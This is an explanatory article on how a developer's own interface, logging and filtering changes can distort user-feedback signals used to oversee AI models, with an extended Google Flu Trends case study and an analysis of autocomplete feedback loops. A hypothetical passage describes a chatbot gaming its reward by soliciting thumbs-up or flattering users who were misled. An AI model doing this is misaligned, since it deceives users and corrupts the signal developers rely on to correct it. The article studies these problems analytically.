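# When the oversight signal depends on a platform the AI developer also controls

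## How a company's product produces the feedback on its AI

Companies that offer AI systems to the public learn how well those systems work partly from the people who use them. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, copy an answer or ignore it, and return the next day or cancel. The companies collect these reactions through products they design and keep redesigning, and a redesign can change the reactions even if the AI's quality stays the same.

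In a hypothetical case, a developer moves a chatbot's rating buttons from a menu to beside the button for copying an answer, and adds a short question, "Was this useful?", that pops up when someone copies. The next week, 77% of ratings are positive, up from 57%, although the model is the same. Companies have made similar changes.

That share of positive ratings is an *oversight signal*, meaning any measurement a developer uses to judge or correct an AI system's behaviour. Scores on a fixed test and verdicts from paid reviewers are oversight signals too. Product feedback differs from them because it passes through a *measurement channel*, which is everything between a user's experience and the number the developer records, including the interface, the selection of content, the logging and the filtering. The developer owns the whole channel. A *product change* is any change the developer makes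 to the service, such as a new model, button, ranking rule or logging rule. A *platform effect* is a change in recorded behaviour caused by the platform's design rather than by what the developer wants to measure.

### From a click to a decision

The simplest way to use such a signal is as an evaluation score, with the developer comparing one week's average rating with the previous week's. The developer can also use the ratings to decide whether to launch a model. In an *A/B test*, the developer randomly assigns users to two versions of a product, such as one with the current model and one with a candidate, and compares the recorded results. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes running these tests on a small number of ChatGPT users and looking at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of usage. OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update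 because of good results in such tests, then rolled it back within days.

The developer can also use ratings in training, through a *reward model* trained to predict how much a person would approve of a given answer in a conversation. The developer has the chatbot write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. An error in the ratings then affects the chatbot's behaviour even if nobody looks at a dashboard.

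*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) documents the whole chain in one product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logs what users do, filters the logs, and trains models to predict particular reactions, such as whether the user will reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It uses those two predictions to help select training examples for the next version, then runs a seven-day A/B test on that version. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, because the logged behaviour stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

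A reply within ten minutes is *implicit feedback*, behaviour that a developer reads as a judgement although nobody asked the user for one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write what such behaviour records as a product of two yes-or-no quantities:

*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*

Here *Y*\* is 1 if the user liked the answer, *T* is 1 if the user acts on such feelings, and *Y* is what the log contains. On this model, a user who copies an answer liked it, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or may have liked it and moved on. Wang and colleagues point out that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even when they enjoy it. A product that begins to attract more casual chat will therefore log fewer copies per answer, and a developer who treats an uncopied answer as a disliked one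 will train its reward model on data that falsely show a drop in satisfaction.

### The parts of the measurement channel

Social scientists met this problem earlier, when they began to use social media to measure public opinion. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts the error accounting of survey research to such data. It separates errors caused by a platform's design, by the make-up of its users, and by the way researchers select and clean the records. The hard part is to distinguish what people would have done anyway from "platform-driven behavior," a phrase the paper takes from Ruths and Pfeffer. Applied to feedback on an AI product, the same accounting has five parts.

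Feedback begins with *exposure*, meaning which items or answers the platform showed to which users, because users can react only to what they were shown. A start screen that suggests easy questions will improve any model's ratings.

The feedback also depends on which users respond. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) put the share of interactions that receive a rating at 0.5% to 5% in deployed systems, with dissatisfied users over-represented. They cite one production system, from a 2025 disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, where the raw ratings implied 34% good answers and the corrected estimate was 83%. This is only one system, and the 83% is itself an estimate, but a gap this large suggests that a product change could shift the raw figure considerably by changing who responds.

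The design of the feedback interface also affects what feedback a company receives. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, 32 of which collected feedback. Nearly all of those 32 asked for negative feedback, but far fewer asked for positive feedback or asked for it in as much detail. Some accepted both kinds on the web but only complaints on mobile, so their share of positive feedback would fall if users moved from laptops to phones, even if users' opinions stayed the same. The study also observed 13 eBay users trying a prototype. All of them noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons placed below an answer, but some missed the buttons when they were laid over an image. They disagreed about whether they were rating the answer or the whole feature. Some of those given a scenario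 with a harmful answer ignored the thumbs and looked for a separate way to report it, which suggests that thumbs data can miss some of the worst failures. Thirteen interviews are too few to measure how much these design choices change rating rates.

Two older cases are closer to the moved button. Netflix replaced its five stars with thumbs in 2017, and its *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports that ratings activity rose 200% in tests, to three times its earlier level. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reported that hundreds of thousands of users took part. The films were the same, but Netflix published only the volume of ratings, not whether they also became more favourable. Wikipedia's staff drew that distinction when they planned to add a prominent "Improve this article" link to pages whose feedback form sat unnoticed at the bottom.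 According to The Signpost's *Technology report* (2012), they assumed the link would bring in more feedback and designed the test to find out how it affected the quality.

A click then has to be logged, and the company chooses the rules for logging. If Meta's limit were an hour instead of ten minutes, for example, more conversations would count as continued. Logging can also fail. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose records show activity falling. Listeners may have lost interest, or a faulty join between two database tables may have stopped matching users to their events, causing the system to fill the gaps with zeros.

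Finally, the developer chooses what to filter out. At Meta, Nie and colleagues remove conversations on privacy and safety grounds, thin out near-duplicates, cap any single character at 3% of the data, and ensure that at least 10% of samples are first turns. Each rule has a sensible purpose, and changing any of them changes the data the next model learns from.

### Why the recorded number cannot settle the question

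In general terms the recorded signal is a function of true quality and the five parts:

*S* = *f*(quality, exposure, respondents, interface, logging, filtering)

For one kind of conversation the function has a simple form. Let *q* be the share of answers that are good. Let *a* be the chance that a good answer ends up as a thumbs-up in the final data, and *b* the chance that a bad answer ends up as a thumbs-down. Each of these is itself a product: the chance that the user rates, times the chance that the log catches the rating, times the chance that the filter keeps it. If users who rate do so honestly, the positive share is

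*S* = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

The developer totals the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across all kinds of conversation, and each kind's exposure determines how much it counts.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 80% are good. If 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users rate their answers, they leave 1,600 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down, so 57% of ratings are positive. The company then starts asking for a rating when someone copies an answer. Satisfied users copy answers more often, so their rating rate rises to 5%. They now leave 4,000 thumbs-up against the same 1,200 thumbs-down, and the positive share rises to 77%. The share of good answers is still 80%, but a developer who assumed that rating habits had stayed the same would conclude that it had risen to 91%.

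The developer might look at the totals as well. Ratings have nearly doubled, from 2,800 to 5,200, which is a strong hint that habits have changed. But the hint does not lead back to the quality, because very different systems produce the same two counts:

| Good answers | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 4,000 | 1,200 |
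| 80% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4,000 | 1,200 |

Morandi and Viswanathan describe the difficulty as "two equations in three unknowns". More data of the same kind will not remove it.

Outside knowledge about the channel can narrow the range. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this by simulating users who selectively rated thousands of answers that GPT-4 had already scored. About 62% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Their best method started from rough assumptions about how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied users do. It estimated that 55% were good, with an interval from 38% to 72%, which is too wide to separate 80% from 91%. Versions without those assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points. The researchers expect the assumptions to carry over to new models only while the feedback interface stays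 the same, so they may no longer hold if the company moves the button. The correction can then be less accurate than the raw average. In a run where satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the correction missed the true figure by 12.5 points and the raw average missed it by 2.5.

### Three ways to corrupt the signal

In the chatbot case, the developer's own product changes are the first possible cause to consider. David Lazer and colleagues, writing about the errors of Google Flu Trends, used the term *blue-team dynamics* for data shifts that a service provider causes by changing its service. These shifts can happen without anyone intending to affect the data, since the designer who moved the button may only have wanted people to find it.

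Users can also corrupt the signal on purpose. If the button stayed in its menu, a group could post 2,400 false thumbs-up, raising the count from 1,600 to 4,000, and the developer would see the same 77%. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that feedback is honest. They name coordinated manipulation as an open problem, including machine-written ratings designed to defeat a correction.

The model can also change the counts. Suppose training rewards thumbs-up, and the chatbot learns to end its good answers by asking for one. If that raises the rating rate of satisfied users from 2% to 5%, the counts are again 4,000 and 1,200. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Flattery is a more worrying form, because it can draw a thumbs-up from a user whom the answer has misled. A moved button calls for a new baseline, false votes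 call for removing accounts, and a hacked reward calls for a change in training.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself has caused. One example is a recommender that its developer judges by how well it predicts clicks. It can score better by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict, and in simulations some training methods favoured the second route. The mix of users may change, as when an outlet that publishes inflammatory material drives moderate readers away, or the same users may come to want different things. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be harmless or even intended. A collision warning that works, for example, changes the driving data it receives because there are fewer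 near-crashes. The shift is a problem for a chatbot's developer when the model's flattery drives away users who wanted criticism, because those who stay rate it highly and the developer's later data omit the opinions of those who left.

### What control of the platform gives the developer

A developer that owns the platform where it collects feedback can disturb its own oversight signal with any release. It also has records that outsiders lack. Sen and colleagues describe researchers who must work with whatever traces a platform chooses to share, while the developer has the date when a feedback button moved, the unfiltered log, and the filter's rules.

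Records of this kind matter because a correction that assumes the wrong cause can make an estimate less accurate than no correction would. Leest and colleagues simulated both versions of the streaming example and estimated the accuracy of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. When the users really had changed, a standard method that attributes any shift to a change in the users was off by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the database join had failed, the same method was off by 0.16, while assuming that accuracy had not changed was off by 0.09. They argue for recording what each step of the pipeline does, so that a failed join can be identified as the cause.

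The developer can also run an experiment that shows the old button to a random half of its users and the new button to the other half, with the same model behind both. Average answer quality is then equal across the halves, so any reliable difference in the ratings is a platform effect. The developer can keep a *holdout*, a group of users who stay on an older version, as a baseline for later changes. It can also take an *anchor measurement* of the same quantity outside the product being changed, for example by paying reviewers to grade a random sample of answers. In the chatbot case, these reviewers would find about 80% of answers good both before and after the move.

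These tools do not guarantee a useful answer. OpenAI ran A/B tests before the GPT-4o launch and later concluded that the tests had lacked the right signals to show the model's flattery in enough detail. Test design also matters. If the chatbot's developer had released a new model on the same day as the new button and tested the two together, it could not have told whether the model or the button caused any difference in ratings.

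## Google Flu Trends and the changes to Google Search

Google faced a version of this problem long before chatbots collected user ratings. From 2008 to 2015 it ran Google Flu Trends, a free service that estimated flu levels from people's searches. One team used the searches to measure illness while other teams kept redesigning the search engine where people made them. The estimates went badly wrong, and accounts still differ on whether the redesigns were to blame.

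The size of the errors is known because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) independently measured the same quantity. About 2,700 health-care centres report to the CDC what share of their patients have a flu-like illness, a set of symptoms that includes high fever. The CDC publishes the result one to two weeks late, and Flu Trends aimed to give the same number within about a day.

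### From searches to doctor visits

To build the service, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues counted how often people entered each of the 50 million most common searches in the United States between 2003 and 2008, by week and by state (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). They divided each count by the total number of searches in that state and week so that growth in the use of Google would not look like an epidemic.

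The team then tested each candidate search separately for how well it reproduced the CDC's figures in each of nine regions. The program ranked the searches purely by fit, regardless of whether they had anything to do with flu. The sum of the top 45 gave the best estimates for weeks held back from the fitting. Those 45 concerned flu complications, remedies, symptoms and the like. The top 100 also included searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Accuracy dropped steeply when the team added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

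The final model is a single equation:

logit(*P*) = β0 + β1 × logit(*Q*) + ε

Here *P* is the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of all searches that use one of the 45 chosen queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds. Ginsberg and colleagues estimated the constants β0 and β1 from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures for 42 later weeks set aside for testing.

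The equation has no term for the search engine, so once β0 and β1 are fixed, any rise in *Q* raises the estimate of illness, whatever the cause. The model also counted "indications of flu" and "flu indications" as different searches, so a search suggestion that steered people towards a standard phrase could raise *Q* even if nobody searched more often. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people or the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause false alarms, but they did not mention changes to Google Search.

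### The size of the errors

Flu Trends first erred in spring 2009, when it underestimated the opening wave of the swine flu pandemic. Google launched a new model that September. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports that the new model used about 160 searches and had far more about flu symptoms than the original model had.

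The new model later overestimated flu levels. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimates exceeded the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the official figure in 2012–13. For the week of 13 January 2013, eWeek reported an estimate of 10.56% of doctor visits, compared with the CDC's 4.52%.

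The errors of 2011–12 drew little notice because few people were ill. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was 64.7% too high, but the error in percentage points was only about a fifth of the error a year later. Google's engineers judged the model by its error in percentage points, so the problem appeared to start in 2012–13.

Flu Trends' high correlation with official data also hid the problem. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the two over ten seasons. In 2012–13 they rose and fell together closely (*R*² = 0.90), yet Flu Trends showed 2.68 times as much illness above the normal baseline. This can happen because doubling every number in a series doesn't change its correlation with another series. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own account, treats the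 size of an epidemic as generally less important than when it starts and peaks. But Olson and colleagues found that Flu Trends also got the timing wrong, putting the start of the 2012–13 season eight weeks early and its peak three weeks late.

### How a suggestion could become an estimate of illness

In March 2014, Lazer's group argued in the journal Science that changes to Google Search were a more likely cause of Google Flu Trends' errors than the news coverage Google blamed. Google presumably made those changes for business reasons, and they are the original example of blue-team dynamics.

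Smithsonian magazine's *Why Google Flu Trends Can't Track the Flu (Yet)* explains the proposed mechanism. In 2011 Google began recommending related searches for many queries, so a person looking up flu might see a suggestion to search for flu treatments. In 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms. Someone with a sore throat might see both "cold" and "flu", and then search for how to tell them apart. If Flu Trends counted these prompted searches like any others, it would have treated them as signs of illness.

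Suppose 100 people search for flu, and 30 of them would go on to look up a treatment unaided. Google then starts suggesting treatments, and 20% of the other 70 accept. That adds 14 searches, so the count rises from 30 to 44, or by 47%, with no extra illness. More generally, if a share *u* would search unaided and a share *s* of the rest accept the suggestion, the count grows by a factor of

1 + *s*(1 − *u*) / *u*

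Searches that few people would make on their own grow the most. If only 5 in 100 people would have looked up a treatment, the same acceptance rate adds 19 searches and raises the count from 5 to 24, almost five times as many.

If β1 were 1 and every search in the model rose by 47%, Flu Trends would estimate 5.8% of doctor visits when the true figure was 4%. A lasting change like this adds the same amount to logit(*Q*) every week, so Google could have corrected for it by re-estimating β0. Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its models annually, but in Olson and colleagues' comparison, the September 2009 version was still in use in March 2013.

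### What Google's announcements show

Google's posts support the account only in part. The June 2011 announcement, Provine's *Organizing lists of related searches* (2011), gives lists of Greek philosophers, van Gogh's paintings and film casts as examples. None concerns flu or any other illness, though the announcement describes the change as applying to many kinds of search.

Related searches were not new either. *Fresher related search suggestions* (Mukherjee and Westall, 2008) describes them as an existing feature that Google had just updated to reflect the news faster. A search for "tomatoes", for example, now brought up suggestions about a salmonella outbreak. Google fitted its second flu model to data up to September 2009, which already reflected some of the influence of suggestions, so only later changes to them could have made the model less accurate.

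The second announcement is more relevant. In *Improving health searches, because your health matters*, Zeiger (2012) wrote that people who search for a symptom often go on to search for a related condition, and that Google would now list such conditions for them to click. But he published this on 13 February 2012, almost six months after the run of high estimates began and after the 65% overshoot in the first week of January. The lists therefore cannot have started the problem, though they may have added to the larger errors of the following winter.

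Google made many other changes to Search at the same time. Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) reports 40 for that February alone, including wider coverage of related searches, and Lazer's group counted 86 reported changes in June and July. Because so many changes overlapped, the date of an error is weak evidence of which one caused it.

If suggestions did cause much of the flu model's error, they probably worked mainly through searches about symptoms, such as those comparing a cold with flu. According to Cook and colleagues, searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the search volume in the 2009 model before the pandemic, while cold and flu remedies accounted for only 4%. A 47% rise in symptom searches would raise the total by 32%, but the same rise in remedy searches would raise it by only about 2%. For remedies alone to produce a 50% overestimate, with β1 at 1, their search volume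 would have to grow more than thirteenfold. These are rough calculations, because Google did not publish the full list of searches or say how the mix had changed by 2012.

Lazer's group also looked for searches that rose and fell with the errors in Flu Trends. Google Correlate, a public tool, took a series of numbers and found searches that followed the same pattern over time. The group used it to compare the searches that matched the Flu Trends estimates with those that matched the CDC's data. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, tracked the errors closely.

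This fits the proposed mechanism, but it would also fit a panic, since worried people also look up treatments and compare their symptoms. The method shows which searches rose along with the error, but not why people made them. Correlate also had only national data, whereas Google had built the model from regional data, and Correlate did not return the sample searches that Google had published.

### Media panic, overfitting and the missed pandemic

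In Google's explanation, Copeland and colleagues concluded that heightened media coverage in the 2012–13 season had led worried people to search. InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* adds that Google had built its safeguards for surges of a few days, but this one lasted months.

There is good evidence that news can distort search data. When Cook and colleagues evaluated the models for 2009, they left out two weeks around the start of May because of "tremendous media attention". *Algorithmic futures* (Duclos, 2019) describes a loop in the winter of 2012–13, when journalists cited Flu Trends' record estimates in alarming stories, which may have prompted even more searches. If so, the estimates helped change their own inputs, which is an example of what Krueger and colleagues defined as auto-induced distributional shift.

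Lazer and colleagues object that the 2009 model had coped with earlier scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. Google had fitted the model using data from 2005–06 and the first months of the swine flu pandemic, so its good results for those periods are weaker evidence than they seem. Autumn 2009 was a fairer test because the model was running on new data. Flu Trends' estimates were still below the official figures, even though the news was full of swine flu.

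Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the 2012–13 news spike cannot explain why the estimates were already more than 50% too high a year earlier. Google's chart comparing errors with news coverage did not help answer this objection, because its news data appeared to start only in 2010 and so left out both earlier scares.

A third explanation is *overfitting*, which happens when a model picks up patterns peculiar to its training data. With 50 million candidates and 1,152 data points, some searches were bound to match by chance or because they were seasonal. The points were also less informative than their number suggests, since they covered only four winters and flu rises in most regions at about the same time. Lazer's group called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". Cook and colleagues took that version's success on a season held out from training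 as a sign that Google had not overfitted, but a winter detector would also do well on that season because it was another ordinary winter.

The spring wave of 2009 was the first real test of Google Flu Trends outside winter. The next table gives each epidemic's size as Olson and colleagues measured it, by adding up the weekly percentage points of doctor visits above the expected baseline.

| Epidemic in the United States | CDC data | Flu Trends at the time | Flu Trends divided by CDC |
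|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.74 |
| 2012–13 | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 |

Changes in how people searched explain much of the first model's underestimate in the spring. Almost half of the model's search volume concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms, and Cook and colleagues found that people made fewer of these searches than the level of illness predicted. This explanation doesn't depend on any change to Google Search, and search suggestions would have made the estimates too high rather than too low.

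Dependence on the season might also explain some of the overestimation in 2011–12. The CDC's data show that flu arrived unusually late that winter, near the end of February. Flu Trends put the start eight weeks earlier, close to when flu begins in a typical year. A model that partly tracked winter would make that mistake. Seasonal dependence doesn't explain 2012–13 well, though, because flu came early that season and the estimates were more than double the official figure.

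The explanations can also combine. Google's suggestions followed current events, so a wave of news stories could change both people's worries and the suggestions they saw. Suggestions that people accepted could then become part of the search data that shaped later suggestions.

### Why outsiders could not settle the cause

The evidence for a platform effect is correlational. Lazer's group showed that Google had changed its search engine and that certain searches were correlated with Flu Trends' errors. They could not rerun the winter of 2012 without the search suggestions, so they could not measure how many flu searches the suggestions had added. The search changes plausibly contributed to the errors, but by an unknown amount.

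Poor records also made it harder for outsiders to check the estimates. Lazer and colleagues discovered that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for past years actually held the 2008 model's results. They confirmed this only by finding an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive. For one week in October 2013, Google's main page showed an estimate of 1.405% of doctor visits, while its file of past estimates showed 0.328%, although both supposedly came from the same algorithm. The researchers tried to ask Google about this but could not reach anyone.

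Google itself was in a much better position, because it could have logged clicks on suggestions separately from typed searches, or hidden the suggestions from a random group of users and compared how often each group looked up flu. It had also tried a more direct check. Search Engine Land's *Feeling Sick?* describes an experiment in which Google asked a small random sample of people searching on health topics whether illness had prompted the search. Zeiger, who later announced the lists of conditions, oversaw it. Repeating the question before and after the lists launched could have shown whether the share of flu searches from people dealing with illness had fallen. Either suggestions or news could have caused a fall, but it would have warned Google that its signal had changed.

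### Correcting the estimate with official data

The researchers could reduce the error without knowing its cause. They combined three kinds of information: the current Flu Trends estimate, the CDC's figures from earlier weeks, and the time of year. With *F* for the CDC's figure, *G* for the Flu Trends estimate and *t* for the current week, the model is

*F*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*G*(*t*) + *b*₂*F*(*t* − 2) + *b*₃[*G*(*t* − 2) − *F*(*t* − 2)] + *b*₄[*G*(*t* − 3) − *F*(*t* − 3)] + week-of-year effect

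The terms in square brackets are the recent errors of Flu Trends. They help because the errors persisted. If Flu Trends was too high two weeks ago, it was probably still too high, and the model could correct for that.

Lazer's group compared the methods by mean absolute error, the average distance from the CDC's eventual figure, in percentage points of doctor visits. Flu Trends alone had an error of 0.486. A model using only the CDC's older figures and the time of year was more accurate, with an error of 0.311. Combining both brought the error down to 0.232, 52% lower than Flu Trends alone and 25% lower than the official data alone. The differences were all statistically significant. The searches did contain information about flu, but Google needed to compare them regularly with the official figures to extract it.

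The correction lags because the newest official figure is two weeks old. A product change that suddenly raises searches will distort the estimate for at least two weeks before the error terms can respond. The correction also needs someone else to measure the same quantity regularly. The CDC did that for flu, but a chatbot's developer would have to arrange its own reference measurement of how many answers were good.

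The CDC's data are imperfect too. They count people who visit a doctor, so they shift when people become more or less willing to go. Cook and colleagues note evidence that in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, people with mild symptoms sought care more readily than usual.

### The 2013 update and the closure

In autumn 2013 Google revised the model, assuming that news coverage was the cause. It damped unusual spikes linked to the media and switched to ElasticNet, a form of regression that limits overfitting by shrinking the weights on individual predictors.

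Lazer and colleagues evaluated the first season and found that the estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. The mean absolute error was 0.211, compared with 0.233 for a model using only the CDC's older figures and the time of year, but the difference was not statistically significant. The combined model had an error of 0.085. That improvement was not statistically significant with only thirty weeks of national data, but it was when the researchers compared results across regions.

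The update lowered the estimates by about 12% in the weeks for which both versions existed. Lazer and colleagues could not tell whether the model now tracked illness more accurately or just gave smaller numbers. They also thought it was risky to damp searches during heavy news coverage of flu, because a severe epidemic produces heavy coverage as well as many sick people. Damping short spikes would also not correct any error caused by lasting changes to the search engine.

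Google wrote that the revised model had performed within its historic range, but it changed the method for the following season. Until then, it had used official data only for the initial training and had let each model run through the season. The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014) reported that the new version learned continuously from the CDC's reports, which was close to what the critics had recommended. Less than a year later, in August 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that the company would end the public website and instead supply its search data to research institutions.

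### Later reassessments

After Google Flu Trends closed, Lazer and his co-author Ryan Kennedy wrote that the service had repeatedly done well for two or three years, then failed badly and needed substantial revision (quoted in infoDOCKET's *What We Can Learn from the Epic Failure of Google Flu Trends*, 2015). Such a cycle would be expected if the link between searches and illness changed over time, whether users or the company caused the change.

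Other researchers showed that more frequent recalibration helps. *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (Santillana, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) presented a revision of Flu Trends, built outside Google, that reselected its search terms and updated each week with CDC data. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) described a model that enters each search term separately instead of adding them all into one total. If a product change inflates one search, such a model can reduce the weight on that search and keep the others. The method was twice as accurate as a model that combined Flu Trends with past official figures, even though it used only the lower-quality search data that Google made public.

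Improving the forecasts did not establish why the earlier ones had been wrong. Duclos accepts that public anxiety distorted the search data, but also faults Google for ignoring changes to its own search environment. He offers no new measurement of either effect. A 2021 review, *Social media*, attributes the overestimates to news coverage and to searches for illnesses with similar symptoms, and leaves out changes to the search engine.

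Several members of Lazer's group later collected the kind of evidence that the dispute had lacked. *Survey Data and Human Computation for Improved Flu Tracking* (Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues, 2020) linked people's searches to their survey answers, so researchers could check whether the person searching for flu was ill.

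## Autocomplete and other suggestions that are counted as user behaviour

In the Flu Trends dispute, Google's search suggestions may have distorted the data used by a separate product. Autocomplete, the list of possible searches that appears while someone types, can also distort the data used to generate it. A search engine chooses these suggestions partly by how often people have searched for them, and when someone accepts one, the log records another search for it.

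Google says its autocomplete predictions reflect real searches. Its systems look for common queries that match what the user has typed so far, and also consider language, location, the user's past searches and whether interest in a query is rising. eBay has used a simpler method that scores past queries by frequency and suggests the most popular matches. *Efficient and Effective Query Auto-Completion* (2020) reports that this method works well at eBay.

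In *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, Hiemstra (2020) describes how more users select a query once the system recommends it, and how their selections become training data for later suggestions. Hiemstra was concerned with false and offensive completions, which people may click because they are confused or stunned, but the same thing can happen with any phrase.

### When the loop settles and when it runs away

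Suppose 5% of the people who type "flu" would go on to search for "flu treatment" without any help. Once the search engine suggests that phrase, the log contains two groups of people:

recorded share = unaided share + share added by accepted suggestions

As the recorded share grows, the phrase moves up the list, so more people see it and accept it. The simplest way to express this is to make the added share proportional to the share recorded in the previous round:

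*r*ₙ₊₁ = *u* + *k* × *r*ₙ

Here *u* is the unaided share, *r*ₙ is the recorded share after the search engine has updated its suggestions *n* times, and *k* is the number of extra searches the suggestion prompts for each search recorded in the previous round. If *k* is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the recorded share settles at *u* / (1 − *k*). If *k* is 1 or more, the additions never shrink and the share keeps rising.

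| *k* | Start | After 1 update | After 3 | After 7 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 10.0% | Settles at 10% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 9.5% | 17.2% | 28.5% | Settles at 50% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 11.0% | 26.8% | 82.5% | Runs away |

With *k* at 0.5, the interest recorded in the log levels off at twice the unaided interest. A steady 10% doesn't rule out the loop, because an analyst would see the same figure if 10% of people would have searched for flu treatments unaided and the suggestion had added nobody.

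In the runaway case, the formula stops holding before the phrase's share reaches 100%, because some people ignore every suggestion. The share ends up near a limit set by how many people will accept the phrase.

Real lists also have a limited number of places, so whether a phrase is suggested can depend on past events. Suppose the search engine suggests "flu treatment" only if its recorded share was at least 8% the week before, and 10% of the people who would not otherwise have searched for it accept the suggestion. Without the suggestion the share is 5%, so the phrase stays off the list. Once the phrase is on the list, its share rises to 5% + 10% × 95% = 14.5%, which is enough to keep it there. If a news story raises unaided interest to 9% for one week, the phrase gets onto the list and stays there after interest falls back to 5%, with a recorded share almost three times the unaided one.

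### How far suggestions change searches

Amazon's logs show that suggestions have many opportunities to influence what people search for. Everaert, Patki and colleagues (2024) released 395 million searches from September 2023 in *AmazonQAC*, together with the letters shoppers typed before each one. Shoppers typed about 48% of the final search term before selecting it. In 13% of searches they chose a suggestion that did not begin with what they had typed, as when "ipad ca" became "case for ipad". One shopper typed "sink rack" and the log recorded "sink rack for bottom of sink". The shopper may have wanted exactly that, or any sink rack might have done, and the log doesn't show what they would have typed with suggestions turned off.

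This also affects how companies test new versions of autocomplete. The best model that Everaert and colleagues trained put the logged search term among its ten suggestions in 37% of test cases. But Amazon's existing autocomplete had helped produce those logged terms, so part of a new system's score comes from repeating the old system's suggestions.

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a suggestion from existing demand. *How Does Prepopulating Search Bars with Keywords Affect Online Consumer Behavior?* describes one on a large shopping platform, where 72,587 consumers saw one of three types of keyword already filled in. Keywords for trending categories led people to discover and buy items from those categories. Some of the added demand was real, since people spent money on it, but the platform had helped to create it. A platform that treated those searches as evidence of what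 shoppers already wanted would overestimate the category's popularity.

The evidence from web search is weaker. Google announced in 2016 that it had removed the suggestion "are Jews evil". Hiemstra cites an analysis by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz in which people asked such questions about 10% less often in the following 12 months than in the 12 months before. In the formula above, removing a suggestion lowers the recorded share from *r* to *u* = *r*(1 − *k*), so a 10% fall would put *k* at about 0.1, far too low for a runaway loop. *Hidden hate*, a report on antisemitic searches, concludes that Google had been directing people to searches they might not otherwise have made. That is plausible, but the before-and-after comparison has no control group. Bad publicity often comes before such removals, and searches by curious readers may have inflated the earlier count. Many similar suggestions also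 remained two years later, which would make the measured fall too small.

A single value of *k* would not fit all searches. *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions* (Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier research in which people relied on suggestions more when their original query was rare or only one word long. In that research, suggestions also seemed particularly important for unfamiliar topics. If so, logs would be least reliable as a record of independent demand when users search for topics they don't know well.

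One way to break the loop is to take suggestions from a source other than the search log. Hiemstra built them from the clickable text of links on web pages and tested both methods on 952 searches from an old AOL log. The score was the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct suggestion, so a system that always put it first would score 1. Link text scored higher after two typed words (0.415 to 0.354), but the search log scored higher after three letters (0.135 to 0.066). A weakness of link text is that people can create links to manipulate it.

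### Writing assistants

Writing assistants suggest whole phrases or sentences, which gives them more influence over what a person writes. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments on this in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

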